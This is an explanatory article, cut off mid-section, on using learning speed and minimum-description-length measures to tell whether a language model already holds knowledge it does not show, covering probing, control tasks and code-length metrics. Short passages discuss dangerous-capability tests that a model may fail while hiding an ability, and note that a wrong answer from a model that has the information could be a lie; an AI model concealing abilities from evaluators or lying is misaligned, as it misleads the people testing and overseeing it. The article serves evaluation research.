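# Learning speed as evidence of what an AI model already knows

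## What does it mean for a model to know something it does not show?

Learning speed is how fast a model improves at a task as it trains on examples of that task. Researchers use it as evidence of what the model knew beforehand. A model that fails a task and then masters it after a handful of examples seems to have had most of the skill already, much as a person who speaks fluent Spanish after a week in Madrid has probably spoken it before. But the model may instead be a fast learner. This question comes up mostly in safety tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers need to know whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or has it but did not show it on that test.

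### Training, testing and surprise

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. Developers set most of these in pretraining, using an automatic procedure that works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next more probable. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a model that has information about physicists predicts text about them better than one that doesn't, so pretraining leaves many facts in the parameters, in a form that no one can read directly.

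The easiest way to find out what a model knows is to prompt it. The tester types a question, perhaps with a few solved examples above it, and reads the answer, without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, by continuing the model's training on examples of one task. Researchers with access to a model's inner workings can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text). A probe also learns from examples, so when a probe or a fine-tuned model succeeds, it is unclear whether the original model already had the information or the training supplied it.

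Loss tracks a model's progress more finely than marking its answers right or wrong, because it measures how improbable the right answer was under the model's predictions. If the model gives the right answer probability *p*, the loss on that example is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and 10 bits for 1 in 1,024, but only about 0.15 bits for 90%. The unit comes from data compression. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss is the length of the message needed to tell someone the right answer if they already have the model's predictions.

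A learning curve plots a model's error or loss on new examples against the number of examples it has trained on. A steep early drop means the model is learning fast. The online code length is the sum of the model's losses, in bits, on each new example before it trains on that example.

### Three models that fail the same test

In a hypothetical case, a tester asks three models to write words in "clerks' code", which shifts each letter eleven places forward in the alphabet, so CAT becomes NLE. All three get every word wrong.

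One of them, the informed model, was pretrained on a manual of clerks' code, and its parameters hold the rule. But it answers any question about codes with a paragraph of history, because its developers later fine-tuned it to do so. The quick learner was never trained on clerks' code, but it was trained on many other puzzles with shifting letters and can pick up a pattern from one or two cases. The slow learner has neither advantage and needs thousands of examples, working the code out more or less letter by letter.

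Now the tester trains each model on two examples, CAT and DOG with their encodings. The informed model and the quick learner then encode everything correctly, while the slow learner still fails. The tester cannot tell the first two apart from their scores alone. Only the informed model had latent knowledge, meaning information about the task that was already in its parameters but did not show in its ordinary answers. The quick learner had general learning ability, the capacity to pick up new tasks fast without stored information specific to them. Training on the two examples was therefore elicitation for the informed model, because it brought out an ability the model already had, and teaching for the quick learner.

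Real models do fail in the way the informed model fails. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Khan, Wu and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg, which is 1939. The prompt contained no question, only pairs of names and birth years followed by Grünberg's name. After a single pair, Einstein and 1879, the model continued with 2007. After four correct pairs, it continued with 1939. Grünberg shared a Nobel Prize in 2007, so the model may well have first given the year of his prize. The extra pairs made it clear that the researchers wanted birth years. They could not have supplied the answer, because knowing when Einstein and three other scientists were born is almost no help in working out when Grünberg was, so the year had to come from the model's parameters.

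Khan and colleagues tested four open models on a large set of facts. On average, they recovered 61% of the facts with their bare pairs and 45% with prompts that people had written. So at least 16 of every 100 facts were recovered with the bare pairs but not with the written prompts, even though the models' parameters were unchanged.

The model need not contain a sentence about Grünberg for any of this to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early, although nothing in its code states that aim. The pattern results from many other features of the program. Human memory may be similar. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise, 2018) reviews psychological research and concludes that memory is more like a factory than a storehouse, because it keeps fragments and assembles the content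 at recall, partly under the influence of the cue. "The parameters hold the fact" is best read as the modest claim that a suitable prompt or a little training can draw out the answer without supplying it.

The word "know" also needs care. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that describing early language models as having beliefs was not clearly useful, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for such a description to predict what they do. A skeptic can accept this finding and still deny that the models believe anything. The question of latent knowledge does not depend on resolving that disagreement.

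### Aristotle's grammarian and Audi's dispositions

The distinction between the informed model and the quick learner is an old one. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle describes different senses in which someone can be called "a knower". Any human being is a knower in the sense that humans are capable of having knowledge. A person who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because they can use that knowledge at will if nothing external prevents it. Both are only potential knowers compared with someone who is currently recognizing a letter as an A. To become actual knowers, the untaught person has to change through repeated instruction, while the grammarian only has to start using knowledge they already have. Aristotle writes that whatever brings about this second transition "ought not to be called teaching but something else", and elicitation is a fair modern name for it.

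The fit is good but not perfect. Aristotle does not consider how fast someone learns, so quick and slow learners both belong to his weaker class. He also treats the two transitions as different in kind, and thinks it absurd to say that a builder is "altered" by building. Fine-tuning, however, alters a model's parameters by the same procedure whether it is eliciting knowledge or teaching it, so an observer cannot tell which has happened from the fact that the model changed.

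The philosopher Robert Audi drew a closely related distinction in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994). A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but is not currently thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who still finds plaid ties hideous when his mind is on other things. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that one does not yet have. Frise discusses a case from the philosopher Alvin Goldman that shows the difference. A train passenger wakes from a nap with his eyes still closed. As soon as he opens them, he will believe many things about the landscape outside, but he does not believe them now.

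Philosophers who think of beliefs as bundles of dispositions leave out any disposition that needs new information from the senses before it can operate. One could test a model in the same way, by asking whether its answer depended on information that arrived with the trigger. The passenger's answer plainly did, so by this test the passenger did not already know it. For a fine-tuned model it is harder to say, because training examples both show what the tester wants and carry information about the task.

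An experimenter can sometimes separate the two jobs. When Khan and colleagues wrote their examples as full sentences stating when someone was born, Llama 2 gave Grünberg's birth year correctly even if the years in the examples were false. It seems to have used the examples only as a guide to the form of the answer. When the bare pairs contained false years, the model again gave the wrong answer, 2007, presumably because it had nothing else from which to work out the question.

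Audi also supplied terms for describing dispositions, which *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition* (Byerly, 2012) explains using a fragile glass. The "realization conditions" of fragility are the circumstances that trigger it, in this case enough pressure, and its "constitutive manifestations" are what then happens, in this case shattering. Together these help determine which disposition a thing has. The informed model and the quick learner have different dispositions, but a short course of fine-tuning triggers both, and both then give a run of correct answers. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find conditions that trigger only one. For example, a better-worded request that gives no information about the rule might be enough to get correct answers from the informed model but not from the quick learner.

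Peter Klein's theory of justification requires an endless supply of reasons to be available to anyone with a justified belief. In *Infinitism and Dispositional Beliefs*, Inusah (2014) argues that Klein confuses the disposition to believe with dispositional belief in one of his conditions for availability. Someone who made the same mistake about AI would credit a model with knowing whatever it could quickly learn.

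### The argument from fast learning

Psychologists reason from learning speed to hidden knowledge in people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a subject memorizes arbitrary word pairs such as bird/truck and two weeks later cannot consciously recall most of them. If the subject finds the "forgotten" pairs easier to learn the second time, that reveals a memory of them after all. The reasoning is persuasive because the same person's first attempt sets the normal speed. A model that someone is testing for the first time has no such record, and the argument has to run differently:

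1. The model fails the task.
2. After training on *n* examples, it succeeds.
3. *n* examples are too few to carry the whole skill.
4. So the rest of the skill was already in the model.

The first two premises are observations. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, and intuition is a poor guide to how much information a few examples can carry. In clerks' code, one encoded word is enough to show how to encode any word in the dictionary, which seems like far too much to learn from one example. It is enough because there are only 25 ways to shift the alphabet, and singling out one of them takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. Donoway and colleagues make the general point with toy models, in which a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data.

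Suppose the third premise holds anyway, since one example certainly does not teach a model the alphabet. Then the conclusion is true of both the quick learner and the informed model. In the quick learner, "the rest" was the order of the letters, the idea of a shift, and a general ability to carry a pattern over from examples to new cases. The model had all of that beforehand without knowing clerks' code. The argument therefore establishes only that the model already had some knowledge or ability that helped with the task, which need not include knowledge of the code itself.

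A model with all those ingredients did not know the code, even implicitly. On one common account, a person implicitly believes whatever follows swiftly from what they explicitly believe. For example, most people have never considered whether there are fewer than eleven planets, but it seems natural to say that they believe it. But nothing the quick learner knew implied a shift of eleven rather than ten, so it had to be told. The case for implicit knowledge is stronger where a model has every piece of a skill and only has to combine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that swiftness comes in degrees, so in such cases there may be no sharp line between knowing something and being about to work it out.

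The argument is strongest for arbitrary facts. Other people's birth years do not imply Grünberg's, and picking one year out of a hundred equally likely candidates takes about 6.6 bits of information that the examples do not contain. If the model reliably produces the right year, it almost certainly knew it already. The argument is weakest for rules that a few examples are enough to determine. Many skills that people want to test for, such as finding flaws in software, presumably involve both arbitrary facts and rules of this kind.

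### Why evaluators care

AI companies and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, but a model's failure on such a test is reassuring only if the ability would be hard to add. Donoway and colleagues argue that someone with little data and computing power may be able to release a latent ability. If the ability is absent, that person has to supply the missing information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. A test without examples can give the same score in both cases. The difference matters most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because their developers can't control who fine-tunes them.

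The difference between the informed model and the quick learner matters when good examples are scarce or secret. The quick learner needs correct examples from someone who can already do the task, while the informed model may need only a hint of what is wanted. When good examples are easy to find, an evaluator who cares only about the effort needed to get a model to do the task can reasonably treat the two alike, since a handful of examples is enough for either.

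The distinction also matters for judging honesty. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out that researchers define deception and similar faults in terms of what a model believes and intends. A wrong answer is an error if the model lacks the information, but if the model has it, the answer could be a lie or the result of misreading the question, as when the answer changed from 1939 to 2007.

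## How is learning speed turned into bits?

The argument from fast learning depends on how much information a few examples carry. The number of examples doesn't determine this, so researchers often count bits instead. The method comes from data compression, where Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. It says that the best model of a dataset is the one that lets someone send the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to describe the model. If the model's description weren't counted, the best model would always be a table of all the right answers, because the data would then take no additional bits to send, even though the table is as long as the data.

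### Alice, Bob and the missing labels

In the standard illustration, Alice and Bob have the same inputs, such as photographs. Alice also has labels identifying what each photograph shows, and she wants to send them to Bob without error in as few bits as possible. If she knows of no connection between the photographs and the labels, she has to treat all *K* possible labels as equally likely, so each label takes log₂ *K* bits under what is called the uniform code. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) calculates the total for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, as 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199 kilobits.

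A trained classifier can shorten the message. If Alice and Bob both have its predictions, each label takes only as many bits as the classifier's loss on it. But Bob has no labels to train a classifier with, so Alice must somehow get her classifier to him.

With a two-part code, Alice sends the classifier's parameters and then the labels. The total length is the length of the parameters plus the sum of the losses. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits to send, before any labels. That is roughly 200 times the length of the whole uniform code for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories.

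A variational code, which goes back to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993, saves bits by sending each parameter only as precisely as needed. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a probability distribution over parameter values, α. Training produces a second distribution, β, which is broad for parameters whose exact value hardly matters and narrow for the rest. The message takes KL(β‖α) bits for the model, plus the average loss on the labels for parameters drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, so a parameter whose distribution stays the same adds no bits.

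The online code, also called the prequential code, sends no parameters. Alice and Bob agree on an untrained network, a training procedure and a random seed, so the same data always gives them the same network. Alice sends the first label with the uniform code, and both train on it. Alice then encodes the second label with the new network's predictions, Bob decodes it with his identical copy, and both train again. They repeat this for each remaining label. After the last one, Bob can train on the full dataset and get Alice's final model.

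The formula follows from multiplying probabilities. The probability of the whole sequence of labels is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first example, and so on. Taking −log₂ turns the product into a sum:

L(online) = Σᵢ −log₂ *p*(yᵢ | xᵢ; θᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *n*

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, and θᵢ₋₁ the parameters after training on the first *i* − 1 examples. Retraining after every example is expensive, so researchers usually split the data into *S* blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to *n*:

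L(online) = t₁ log₂ *K* + Σᵢ −log₂ *p*(labels of block *i* + 1 | their inputs; θᵢ), for *i* = 1 to *S* − 1

The first block goes out under the uniform code, and θᵢ now stands for the parameters after training on the first tᵢ examples.

Blier and Ollivier found that different codes give enormously different lengths with neural networks. Under strong assumptions, the two-part code, the online code and the ideal Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates, all converge to the same length on large datasets, but neural networks don't satisfy those assumptions.

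| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |

A network that classifies 93% of photographs correctly compresses the labels well under the online code, despite its millions of parameters, but very poorly under the two-part code.

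### Four labels and the area under a curve

Suppose two learners predict four yes-or-no labels, one after another, and train on each label after seeing it. The table gives the probability each learner assigned to the right answer and the number of bits needed to encode that label.

| Label | Learner A: probability | Learner A: bits | Learner B: probability | Learner B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
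| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.322 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.152 | 0.60 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| Total | | 1.548 | | 3.152 |

The uniform code would need 4 bits, while learner A needs about 1.55 and learner B about 3.15. But both learners favor the right answer on labels 3 and 4, so their accuracy on those labels would be the same.

Each entry in the "bits" columns is the loss on a fresh example, which is the height of the learning curve at that point. If the four losses are drawn as bars one example wide, their total area equals the code length. A curve that drops early has a small area under it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) divides this area with a horizontal line at the final model's loss. The part below the line is the number of bits needed to encode the labels for someone who already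 has the final model. The part above it is an estimate of the bits needed to describe that model, so on this account a simple model is one that a learner can learn from few examples. Surplus description length and excess description length, which later sections discuss, are both areas above a line of this kind.

A total code length depends on how fast a model learns, how well it eventually predicts, and when the experimenter stops. In the small example, if the loss on label 4 is taken as the final level, the area above the line is about 1.25 bits for learner A and 1.49 for learner B. Most of the gap between their totals lies below the line, because B still predicts worse than A after three examples. With more data, B's loss might keep falling, which would move some of those bits above the line.

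Poor early predictions also stay in the total. After 1,000 photographs, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted CIFAR-10 labels better than the uniform code, but its earlier predictions had been so much worse that its running total took 5,000 photographs to catch up with the uniform code's.

The online code guards against memorization. A large network can memorize random labels and score 100% on its training data, but this saves no bits under the online code, because the network has to predict each label before training on it. Blier and Ollivier also prove that if the labels are uniformly random, no code has more than a 1 in 1,024 chance of saving more than about 11 bits on the entire dataset. A large saving has to come from a real regularity or from something the learner already had.

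The statistician A. P. Dawid set out the predict-then-update approach in 1984. It is called "prequential", short for "predictive sequential". Blier and Ollivier applied it to deep networks in 2018. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) used it to measure how quickly pretrained language models adapt to new tasks, and soon afterwards researchers began using it to study what such models contain.

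### Real tags and random tags

A probe that succeeds may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary. If "love" drew the preposition tag, it kept that tag in every sentence. The inputs and possible answers are the same in both tasks, but the control tags don't follow grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

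Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting the sentence around it. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a simple linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The real scores were almost equal, and only the control task showed that the larger probe could learn almost any labeling. Cutting the extra layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Shrinking the probe therefore works, but the experimenter has to search for a suitable size.

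In the founding experiment of description-length probing, Voita and Titov (2020, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*) kept a large probe and changed the measure. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and the data were about 950,000 tagged words from Hewitt and Liang's set-up. Voita and Titov trained the probe on 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50%, each time using the trained probe to encode the next block.

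| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words, no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1 the accuracies are less than six points apart, while the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. Averaged over the dataset, the real tags take about a tenth of a bit per word and the random tags a little over half a bit, compared with 5.5 bits under the uniform code. The random tags can be compressed because words recur, so a probe trained on a few examples of "love" can predict its tag from then on. But it can't predict the random tag of a new word, whereas a rule about verbs also covers verbs that weren't in the probe's training data.

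At layer 0, accuracy gives the wrong ranking. The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, presumably because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag often depends on the sentence. The code is still shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs, and accuracy was misleading in eight of them and code length in none. The variational code gave similar results to the online code, with 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random tags at layer 1. Blier and Ollivier, by contrast, got poor results from variational codes on images. Voita and Titov speculate that the earlier work used a less suitable variational method.

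None of this proves that ELMo had learned grammar. Random tags are harder to learn than real ones for almost any learner, since they amount to a long list of unrelated facts. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal model for such a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task hardly resembles language. A better way to test what ELMo learned in training is to keep the task fixed and change the model. Voita and Titov also did this, on a larger dataset, by replacing everything in ELMo above its word layer with random weights. The code for part-of-speech tags at layer 1 grew from 192 to 294 kilobits, so training had put something useful into those layers. But even with random weights the code was 38.5 times shorter than the uniform code, compared with 58.8 times for the trained model, so a short code on its own is weak evidence about what a model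 learned in training.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) go further in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*. They argue that probing should measure how much easier a representation makes a task to learn, rather than how much linguistic structure it contains. Their measure is Bayesian and closely related to MDL. fastText, an older system that gives each word the same numbers in every context, sometimes scored better on it than BERT, a far more powerful language model from Google. BERT's representations may well contain more information, but fastText's were easier to learn from for those tasks. If Immer and colleagues are right, a short code shows that a representation is useful for learning, and a separate argument is needed to conclude that the model already stores the knowledge.

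### When the whole model learns

A probe starts untrained, and the model under study stays frozen. Researchers can therefore compare two models using the same learner, and any difference in code length comes from the models' activations. Fine-tuning removes this control because the model under study is also the learner.

In the story, Alice and Bob now begin with identical copies of the pretrained model. Nothing already in its parameters counts toward the length of the message, so stored facts about the task and a general ability to spot patterns both make the message shorter. Marty and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining: it has already absorbed structure that the model would otherwise have to learn. The quick learner and the informed model from the clerks' code example could both have very short codes.

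The model that already knew the rule could even have the longer code length, because it still has to learn what kind of answer the tester wants. Suppose the quick learner assumes that clerks' code is some shift of the alphabet. The first letter of NLE then adds about 4.6 bits to its code length, and the remaining letters add almost nothing. The informed model knows the rule but expects to answer with a paragraph of history. If it gives the letter N a probability of 1 in 1,024, that letter alone adds 10 bits.

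Yogatama and colleagues found a related effect when they fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, a set of nearly 90,000 questions whose answers appear in accompanying Wikipedia passages. BERT's online code length was 102.4 kilobits, but it dropped to 31.7 kilobits when they first trained the model on related tasks, including other question-answering datasets. The final score on a standard measure of answer quality barely changed, from 86.5 to 87.1, so it didn't reflect the large difference in learning speed. But a major reason for the drop in code length was BERT's output layer. Without the related training, this layer started from random values, so the first 10,000 examples had to be encoded with the uniform code. After the related training, BERT could predict those examples from the start, and it scored 62.9 before seeing any of SQuAD. Yogatama and colleagues say the model had in effect already learned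 what a question-answering task is.

Today's language models give a probability to every possible answer without a new output layer, so a researcher can normally skip the uniform code and count the model's own loss from the first example. This also means the measurement takes little extra compute. As Donoway and colleagues explain, the online code length can be calculated from the training log by adding up the loss on each batch before the model updates on it. Only the first pass through the data counts, because on a second pass the model has already seen the answers. The result depends on the training procedure as well as the model, including the learning rate and the order of examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend using the same order in every run or averaging over several.

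Even random labels are a less reliable control when the language model itself does the learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate probe with a prompt to the model, and the prompted model reached 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags. Those tags could not have been in the model beforehand, but it presumably already had a good way of telling words apart, which helps with memorizing a tag for each one.

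### Description-length probing in 2026

The method has spread beyond grammar. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) applied it to a small version of Chronos, Amazon's model for forecasting series of measurements. They fed it pure waves of known frequency, froze its parameters and trained probes to tell frequency bands apart. They found that the model's inner layers preserve information about frequency. They report how much a probe shortens the code as a share of the uniform code's length, which makes datasets of different sizes comparable. Their control gives every example its own random label, so a sound probe should not shorten the code at all. This makes it a cleaner benchmark than assigning one random tag per word, which a probe can partly learn. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of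 Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also use MDL probing in research on explanations of language models' behavior.

Many studies still rely on accuracy and selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents control tasks as a baseline for judging probes, and some researchers now design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes still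 beat it. Other researchers use a weak probe. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses a single linear layer on the grounds that it cannot compute its target from weak features. This gives some protection, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right.

Treating the area under the loss curve and above the final loss as the size of the learned model is a heuristic, because every bit Alice sends encodes a label and none encodes the model's parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that this estimate is the difference between two upper bounds, which is not itself a bound. It proposes a stricter method, requential coding, in which Alice sends synthetic examples drawn from a teacher model. The two methods mostly rank datasets alike, but the area estimate is typically several times larger, and requential coding takes two to ten times as long to compute.

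Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, support the heuristic with a proof and experiments. They subtract the final model's loss on its own training data from the online code length, and prove that on average the remainder is at least as large as a suitably defined description length of the trained parameters. The proof requires that the network fit its training labels closely but that those labels not be almost fully identifiable from its parameters, a condition that nobody can check directly for a realistic network. In tests on 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the remainder correlated at 0.92 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Yang and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work.

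## Which measure of learning speed should be used?

Online code length is one of several measures of learning speed that researchers compute from a learning curve. The choice matters because two measures can rank the same two models differently on the same task, and the ranking under a single measure can reverse as the dataset grows.

### Five measures on one curve

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that the common measures are all heights, widths or areas on the same plot. It compares representations, the lists of numbers that different networks produce from the same input, by training a probe on each. The framework applies equally well to training a whole model. In the table, L(*n*) is the average loss on fresh examples after training on *n* examples, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing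 the input, and ε is a target loss that the experimenter chooses.

| Measure | Formula | Place on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (or accuracy) at *n* examples | L(*n*) | Height at *n* |
| Mutual information | H(Y) − the limit of L(*n*) as *n* grows without end | Height at the far right |
| Online code length | L(0) + L(1) + … + L(*n* − 1) | Area under the curve up to *n* |
| Sample complexity | Smallest *n* with L(*n*) ≤ ε | Where the curve crosses a horizontal line at ε |
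| Surplus description length | Sum of max(L(*i*) − ε, 0) over all *i* from 0 | Area between the curve and the line at ε |

Accuracy and code length depend on how many examples the experimenter has, and mutual information assumes an unlimited number of them. Sample complexity and surplus description length (SDL) depend instead on a standard of success.

With a target loss of 0.2 bits, learner A from the four-label example has a sample complexity of 2, because its loss was 1 bit at first, 0.322 after one example and 0.152 after two. Its SDL is (1 − 0.2) + (0.322 − 0.2), or about 0.92 bits. Learner B's loss was still 0.415 bits after three examples, so we know only that its sample complexity is more than 3 and its SDL is at least 2.35 bits.

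### Noisy labels against raw data

An invented case from Whitney and colleagues shows how a ranking can flip. Each input is a row of *d* switches, and a secret list picks out some of them. The label is 1 if an odd number of the listed switches are on and 0 otherwise, a rule called parity. One representation of the input is the correct label, flipped by noise with probability α. The other is the raw row of switches.

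A learner with the noisy label can copy it and score 1 − α from the start, but can never do better. A learner with the raw data has to guess at first, but each labeled row gives it one equation about the secret list. Once it has *d* independent equations, it can solve them by Gaussian elimination, and it makes no more mistakes.

Suppose there are 20 switches and α is 10%. With the noisy label, the loss is 0.469 bits on every example, so the total keeps growing as examples are added. With the raw data, an ideal learner has one bit of loss for each label that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. That can happen only 20 times, so its total loss never exceeds 20 bits.

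| Examples | Accuracy, noisy label | Accuracy, raw data | Code length, noisy label (bits) | Code length, raw data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 50% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 90% | nearly 100% | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 46.9 | 20.0 |

After 10 examples the noisy label scores better than the raw data on both measures, and after 100 the raw data scores better on both. After 30, the noisy label still has the shorter code length, because code length includes the bits from the learner's early guesses, but the raw data scores better on the other measure.

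SDL doesn't change with the size of the dataset, but its ranking can also flip, depending on the target loss. For a target of 0.5 bits, SDL is zero for the noisy label and about 9 bits for the raw data. For a target of 0.1 bits, it is infinite for the noisy label and about 18 bits for the raw data. The experimenter still has to choose the target, but choosing what counts as success is easier to defend than using however many examples happened to be available. All of these figures also depend on the learner. A learner with no method for solving simultaneous equations might need far more than 20 rows.

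The same thing happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to recognize MNIST's handwritten digits from three representations and measured code length in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Representation | Code length, 60 examples | Code length, 31,936 examples | SDL, ε = 0.1 | Sample complexity, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | 123 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
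| Raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder trained on MNIST itself | 94 | 4,898 | over 1,705 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct images) has the shortest code with 60 examples, but the network trained on photographs has the shortest by a wide margin with the full set. The SDL figures come from the full set. At 60 examples, no representation had reached the target, so SDL gave only lower bounds, which is a useful sign that it was too early to compare them. Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal on the part-of-speech task that Voita and Titov used. ELMo's context-free layer 0 had the shortest code after 461 words, but layer 1 had the shortest after about 475,000.

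Marty and colleagues explain why one should expect such crossings even within a single learner. They treat a network as if it selected the predictor that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits that describe the predictor and the bits that correct its wrong or unsure predictions of the labels. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while the real rule takes 600 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut has the smaller total up to 1,250 examples, and the real rule does after that. In their tests on colored digits, where the color was an easy but unreliable clue, networks switched between kinds of predictor in the order that this calculation predicts. A curve that falls early may therefore show that a model has found a shortcut.

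### Where to put the target

If the target loss ε is lower than any predictor can achieve, sample complexity and SDL are infinite for every model. For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs of the whole dataset and using its loss as the target. For practical work, they suggest basing the target on what the system has to do.

They also define a version of SDL whose baseline is the true entropy of the labels, which is the loss of a perfect predictor, and they describe this version as bounded. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) shows that it can grow without limit. For an ideal learner, it equals the information that the data provide about the learner's parameters, and a parameter on a continuous scale can always be learned to another decimal place. For example, estimating the bias of a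 coin adds about half of log₂ *n* bits over *n* flips, or roughly 5 bits after a thousand flips and 10 after a million. Setting the target slightly above the entropy avoids the problem, because the loss eventually falls below the target and the sum stops growing.

### Why Shannon information cannot measure accessible knowledge

Mutual information, as Claude Shannon defined it, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It assumes a predictor with unlimited data and computing power. In clerks' code, NLE has as much information about the meaning of a message as CAT does, because each word determines the other. A message encrypted with a modern cipher that nobody can break also has as much information about its meaning as the original text does.

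More generally, no computation on an input can increase its mutual information with anything else, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. A network's representation of an input therefore can't score higher than the raw input by this measure, however much pretraining the network has had.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* turned this into a proof about BERT. If BERT gives every sentence a different set of numbers, which is almost certain, then one could in principle recover the sentence from its numbers. Converting a sentence to numbers can't add information about grammar, and neither can converting the numbers back, so the two must contain exactly the same amount. The proof doesn't depend on what BERT learned, so it would also apply to a network with random weights, as long as that network gave every sentence different numbers.

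The paper concludes that if mutual information is what matters, there is no difference between a successful probe that finds structure in a representation and one that learns the task itself, a distinction Hewitt and Liang had raised. On this view, researchers should always use the most powerful probe they can train.

The paper's own experiments show that this leaves out how hard the information is to extract. The experiments compared BERT with fastText, which ignores context, on part-of-speech tagging in 11 languages. In English, the best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a tag with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The Turkish result is impossible in theory, because BERT's numbers identify the word and so contain everything that fastText's do. But the probe had only about 38,000 Turkish words to learn from and couldn't extract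 all of that information. The paper concludes that researchers should study "ease of extraction" instead, and leaves others to define it.

### Information that a limited learner can use

One definition had appeared only weeks earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited predictor with a limited one. The experimenter chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as everything that a particular network could compute with some setting of its parameters. Each predictor *f* assigns probabilities to the labels, either after seeing the input *x*, written *f*[*x*], or without seeing it, written *f*[∅]. Then:

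H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) that any *f* in V achieves

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*y*) that any *f* in V achieves

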